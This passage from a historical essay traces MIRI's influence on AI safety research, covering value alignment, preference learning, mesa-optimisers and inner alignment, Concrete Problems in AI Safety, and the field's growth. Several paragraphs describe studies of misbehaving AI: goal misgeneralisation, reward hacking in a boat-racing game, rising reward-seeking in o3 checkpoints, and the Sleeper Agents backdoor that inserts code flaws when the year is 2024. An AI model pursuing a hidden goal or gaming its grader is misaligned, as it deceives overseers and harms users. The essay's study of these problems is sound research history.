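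It is hard to say how much of this came from MIRI. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had played an important part in publicising and sharpening the problem. But to introduce their concern, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cited a 1951 radio address by Alan Turing and a 2008 argument by Steve Omohundro that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. They cited MIRI as the source of a technical problem. A student could therefore learn about value alignment from Russell's group while hardly thinking about MIRI.

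The most widely used version came from the AI laboratories. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety work at the time, explained it in *#3*, a podcast episode by Wiblin (2017). A program begins by acting at random and occasionally shows a person two short video clips of its behaviour. The person picks the better clip, a neural network learns to predict such choices, and the program tries to maximise the predicted approval. This replaces a hand-written goal, which for a task like holding a good conversation would be either too simple or full of errors. OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method together, and two of the researchers involved, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, had also helped to develop MIRI's reflective oracles and their applications. Developers now use descendants of this method to train nearly all chatbots.

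When Daniel Dewey assessed HRAD in 2017, he thought researchers' indifference to it was better evidence about HRAD itself than about social problems, such as dislike of MIRI or confusion about its writing. Those problems should also have reduced interest in other topics MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility and how to specify values. But Berkeley researchers were publishing on both, Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work, and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had consistently found these topics more promising than HRAD.

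Dewey's argument works well against the claim that researchers ignore whatever MIRI proposes, but two differences between the topics weaken it. Many people heard about value alignment from Russell, who co-wrote their textbook, while nobody of similar standing promoted HRAD. Some topics were also easier to start on. Russell's group could turn corrigibility into a two-player game with a page of algebra, and OpenAI could test preference learning with video clips, but a newcomer to Vingean reflection has to learn a good deal of mathematical logic. Dewey was probably right that the content of HRAD mattered more than MIRI's name. But machine-learning researchers may have passed over that content because they could not use it, which is only modest evidence that it was wrong.

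### Inner alignment

Value alignment is about giving a system the right goal, but *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) raised the possibility of a system learning a different goal from the one its designers trained it on. The paper developed the idea MIRI had called subsystem alignment. Its five authors included Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI later that year.

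Training searches for settings of a neural network that score well on some objective. The resulting network may itself work by searching for actions that achieve a goal, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its goal can differ from the training objective, as long as both lead to the same behaviour in the situations that came up during training. Suppose programmers train a program to find the exits of mazes, and every exit has a green sign above it. A program whose goal is to reach exits will score the same as one whose goal is to reach green signs, until someone puts a green sign somewhere else. Getting the learned goal to match the training objective is the inner alignment problem, and getting the training objective to match what people want is outer alignment.

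The paper's conclusion described the work as "still only speculative". If advanced systems are very unlikely to contain mesa-optimisers, inner alignment is not a concern. If mesa-optimisers are likely but developers can find a way to prevent them, doing so may be better than trying to align them. Developers have to solve the inner problem as well as the outer one only if mesa-optimisers are both likely and hard to prevent. The paper called for research into which case applies.

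Machine-learning researchers made the idea testable by setting aside whether a network was searching for ways to achieve a goal, which nobody could reliably tell, and observing what it did in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still jump over obstacles competently, so it had kept its skills but was using them for the wrong goal. The error became much rarer when the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels.

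Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind gave more examples the same year. One program learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program kept following it and losing points. Both groups discussed the 2019 paper, but they defined the problem only by behaviour, so it does not require a mesa-optimiser.

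Hubinger later moved to Anthropic, where he led *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study of language models that had been given a hidden goal. The researchers trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The experiment could not show that ordinary training would produce such a model, because the researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately. But a leading laboratory was now studying a worry that Hubinger and his co-authors had called speculative five years earlier.

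Current studies examine goals that may arise without anyone deliberately instilling them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI used versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues proposed a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. This complicates the lesson of the coin experiment, in which more varied training fixed the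 problem. A program that has seen coins in many places can no longer rely on running to the right, but it could still do well by working out what its grader rewards.

These studies examine what goal a system has actually learned, which is the question posed in the 2019 paper, but they do not depend on its theory of mesa-optimisers. Researchers could also have arrived at the idea of reward-seeking through the problem of reward hacking, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described in plain machine-learning terms in 2016.

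### "Concrete Problems" and its distance from MIRI

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that designers did not intend. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal does not mention vases (a negative side effect), or cover up a mess because it is rewarded for seeing none (reward hacking). It might be unable to ask people about every object before throwing it away, so it would have to learn from limited supervision. While learning, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. If it learned to clean on a factory floor, it might use harsh products that damage an office.

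"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments for each of its problems, which apply to weak systems as well as powerful ones. Amodei described to Wiblin a boat-racing game in which the program earned points for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon full of targets and didn't finish the race. Soares and Fallenstein had used a similar surprise, the circuit that had come to work as a radio, to argue for theory, whereas Amodei used the boat to argue for studying such failures in systems people could already build.

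*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions MIRI in a short section on other communities, under the heading "Futurist Community". It says MIRI studied safety issues that may arise in very advanced AI, including some that the paper also discusses, but "at a more philosophical level" and without much focus on applications to modern machine learning. This was a fair description of MIRI's work at the time, though few computer scientists would like to be called futurists. Amodei and colleagues also cited several MIRI papers, including *Asymptotic Convergence* and an earlier version of *Inductive Coherence*, and thanked Jessica Taylor, a co-author of *Asymptotic Convergence*. When they discussed shutdown, however, they cited the papers from Berkeley and DeepMind but not the earlier MIRI paper.

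Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt, all co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which offered an alternative to MIRI's agenda in the same year that they judged it. This does not make their judgement unfair, since people naturally work on what they find promising, but it is another reason not to count their views as four independent opinions.

In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Amodei explained why he had wanted a different style. He found the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky "quite thought provoking", but he thought that researchers who wanted to know how machine-learning systems go wrong should, for now, stick to the kinds of system that people had built. He wanted something between Bostrom and Yudkowsky's long-range thinking and the scattered technical papers on particular kinds of failure.

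A year later he was blunter, telling Wiblin that he had not been particularly happy with how the AI safety community phrased things. He said it discussed advanced AI in abstract terms, such as utility functions and incentives, with many unstated assumptions and little that anyone could act on. He also thought machine-learning researchers were confused about AI safety, which they largely took to be about machines that turn malevolent and attack their creators. Even those who knew better worried that talking about safety would feed such fears. He thought catastrophe was possible and that people should take it seriously, but he disagreed with people at places like MIRI who thought it was the default outcome, or that avoiding it required solving some incredibly hard mathematical problem.

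His co-author Chris Olah made a similar point on Google's research blog. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion had been very hypothetical and speculative, and that people needed to ground their concerns in real machine-learning research.

The distance was deliberate, but Amodei and his co-authors were avoiding a style of argument more than an institution. They cited MIRI's papers and thanked one of its researchers, which they would hardly have done if they had feared being associated with it. The choice was about substance as well as presentation. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a discussion with him, Amodei thought safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning even for someone with no interest in the long term, because experiments would then expose its mistakes.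 He would probably have wanted such work even if every researcher had admired MIRI.

His account partly supports Open Philanthropy's complaint, since he had to overcome his colleagues' suspicion of the subject. But he traced that suspicion to the idea of malevolent machines, which MIRI did not believe in. MIRI argued that a machine could be dangerous just by pursuing a badly chosen goal. Researchers also commonly resisted long-term questions when MIRI was not the topic. Ariel Conn, who interviewed Amodei in 2016, had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer. She noticed that researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then raised control and transparency when they described their own work. She also recalled Andrew Ng comparing worry about long-term AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

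The approach worked, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the original paper's list of problems a commonly cited taxonomy, although it also examines real cases and finds aspects that the list does not adequately cover. The original paper did not persuade everyone at first, even at OpenAI. Amodei said in 2017 that many of his colleagues cared about safety but doubted that anyone could usefully work on it yet. That was their main doubt, and agent foundations had done little to remove it. When Amodei and Christiano showed these colleagues the preference-learning results, some saw the point immediately, while others thought it was just machine learning and could not see its relevance to advanced AI.

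### How much the field grew

In July 2017 OpenAI's safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, out of about 55 staff, with a third member due to arrive within weeks. AI safety research has grown a lot since then. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that the number of research articles on AI safety rose by 315% between 2017 and 2022, though they still made up only about 2% of all AI research. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the field, estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. These figures depend heavily on how safety is defined. The Georgetown figure includes a lot of work on the reliability of ordinary systems, by people who may never have thought about MIRI, whereas McAleese counted mainly people at organisations concerned with advanced AI.

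This growth shows that MIRI did not make researchers avoid the subject altogether, but its reputation could easily have slowed the field. A rise of 315% in five years is about 33% a year. Had the field grown by 40% a year without MIRI's reputation, it would have been about 30% larger by 2022. AI also became far more capable and better funded in these years, which would have brought people into safety research whatever they thought of MIRI.

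A fairer test would compare these subjects with a similar one that had no link to MIRI. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network fail, are a poor comparison because anyone with a trained image classifier could produce one in an afternoon and report how often the attack succeeded. They attracted thousands of papers, far more than corrigibility did, but the subject would probably have been more popular even if MIRI had invented it.

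The people who brought MIRI's ideas into machine learning are also a biased sample of machine-learning researchers. Armstrong, Christiano, Leike and Hubinger had all worked with MIRI or its researchers, and clearly did not mind the association. Their success shows that a link with MIRI did not prevent researchers from having good careers or being listened to at the leading laboratories. It is much weaker evidence about researchers who, for example, read one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2012, disliked it, and never looked at the subject again.
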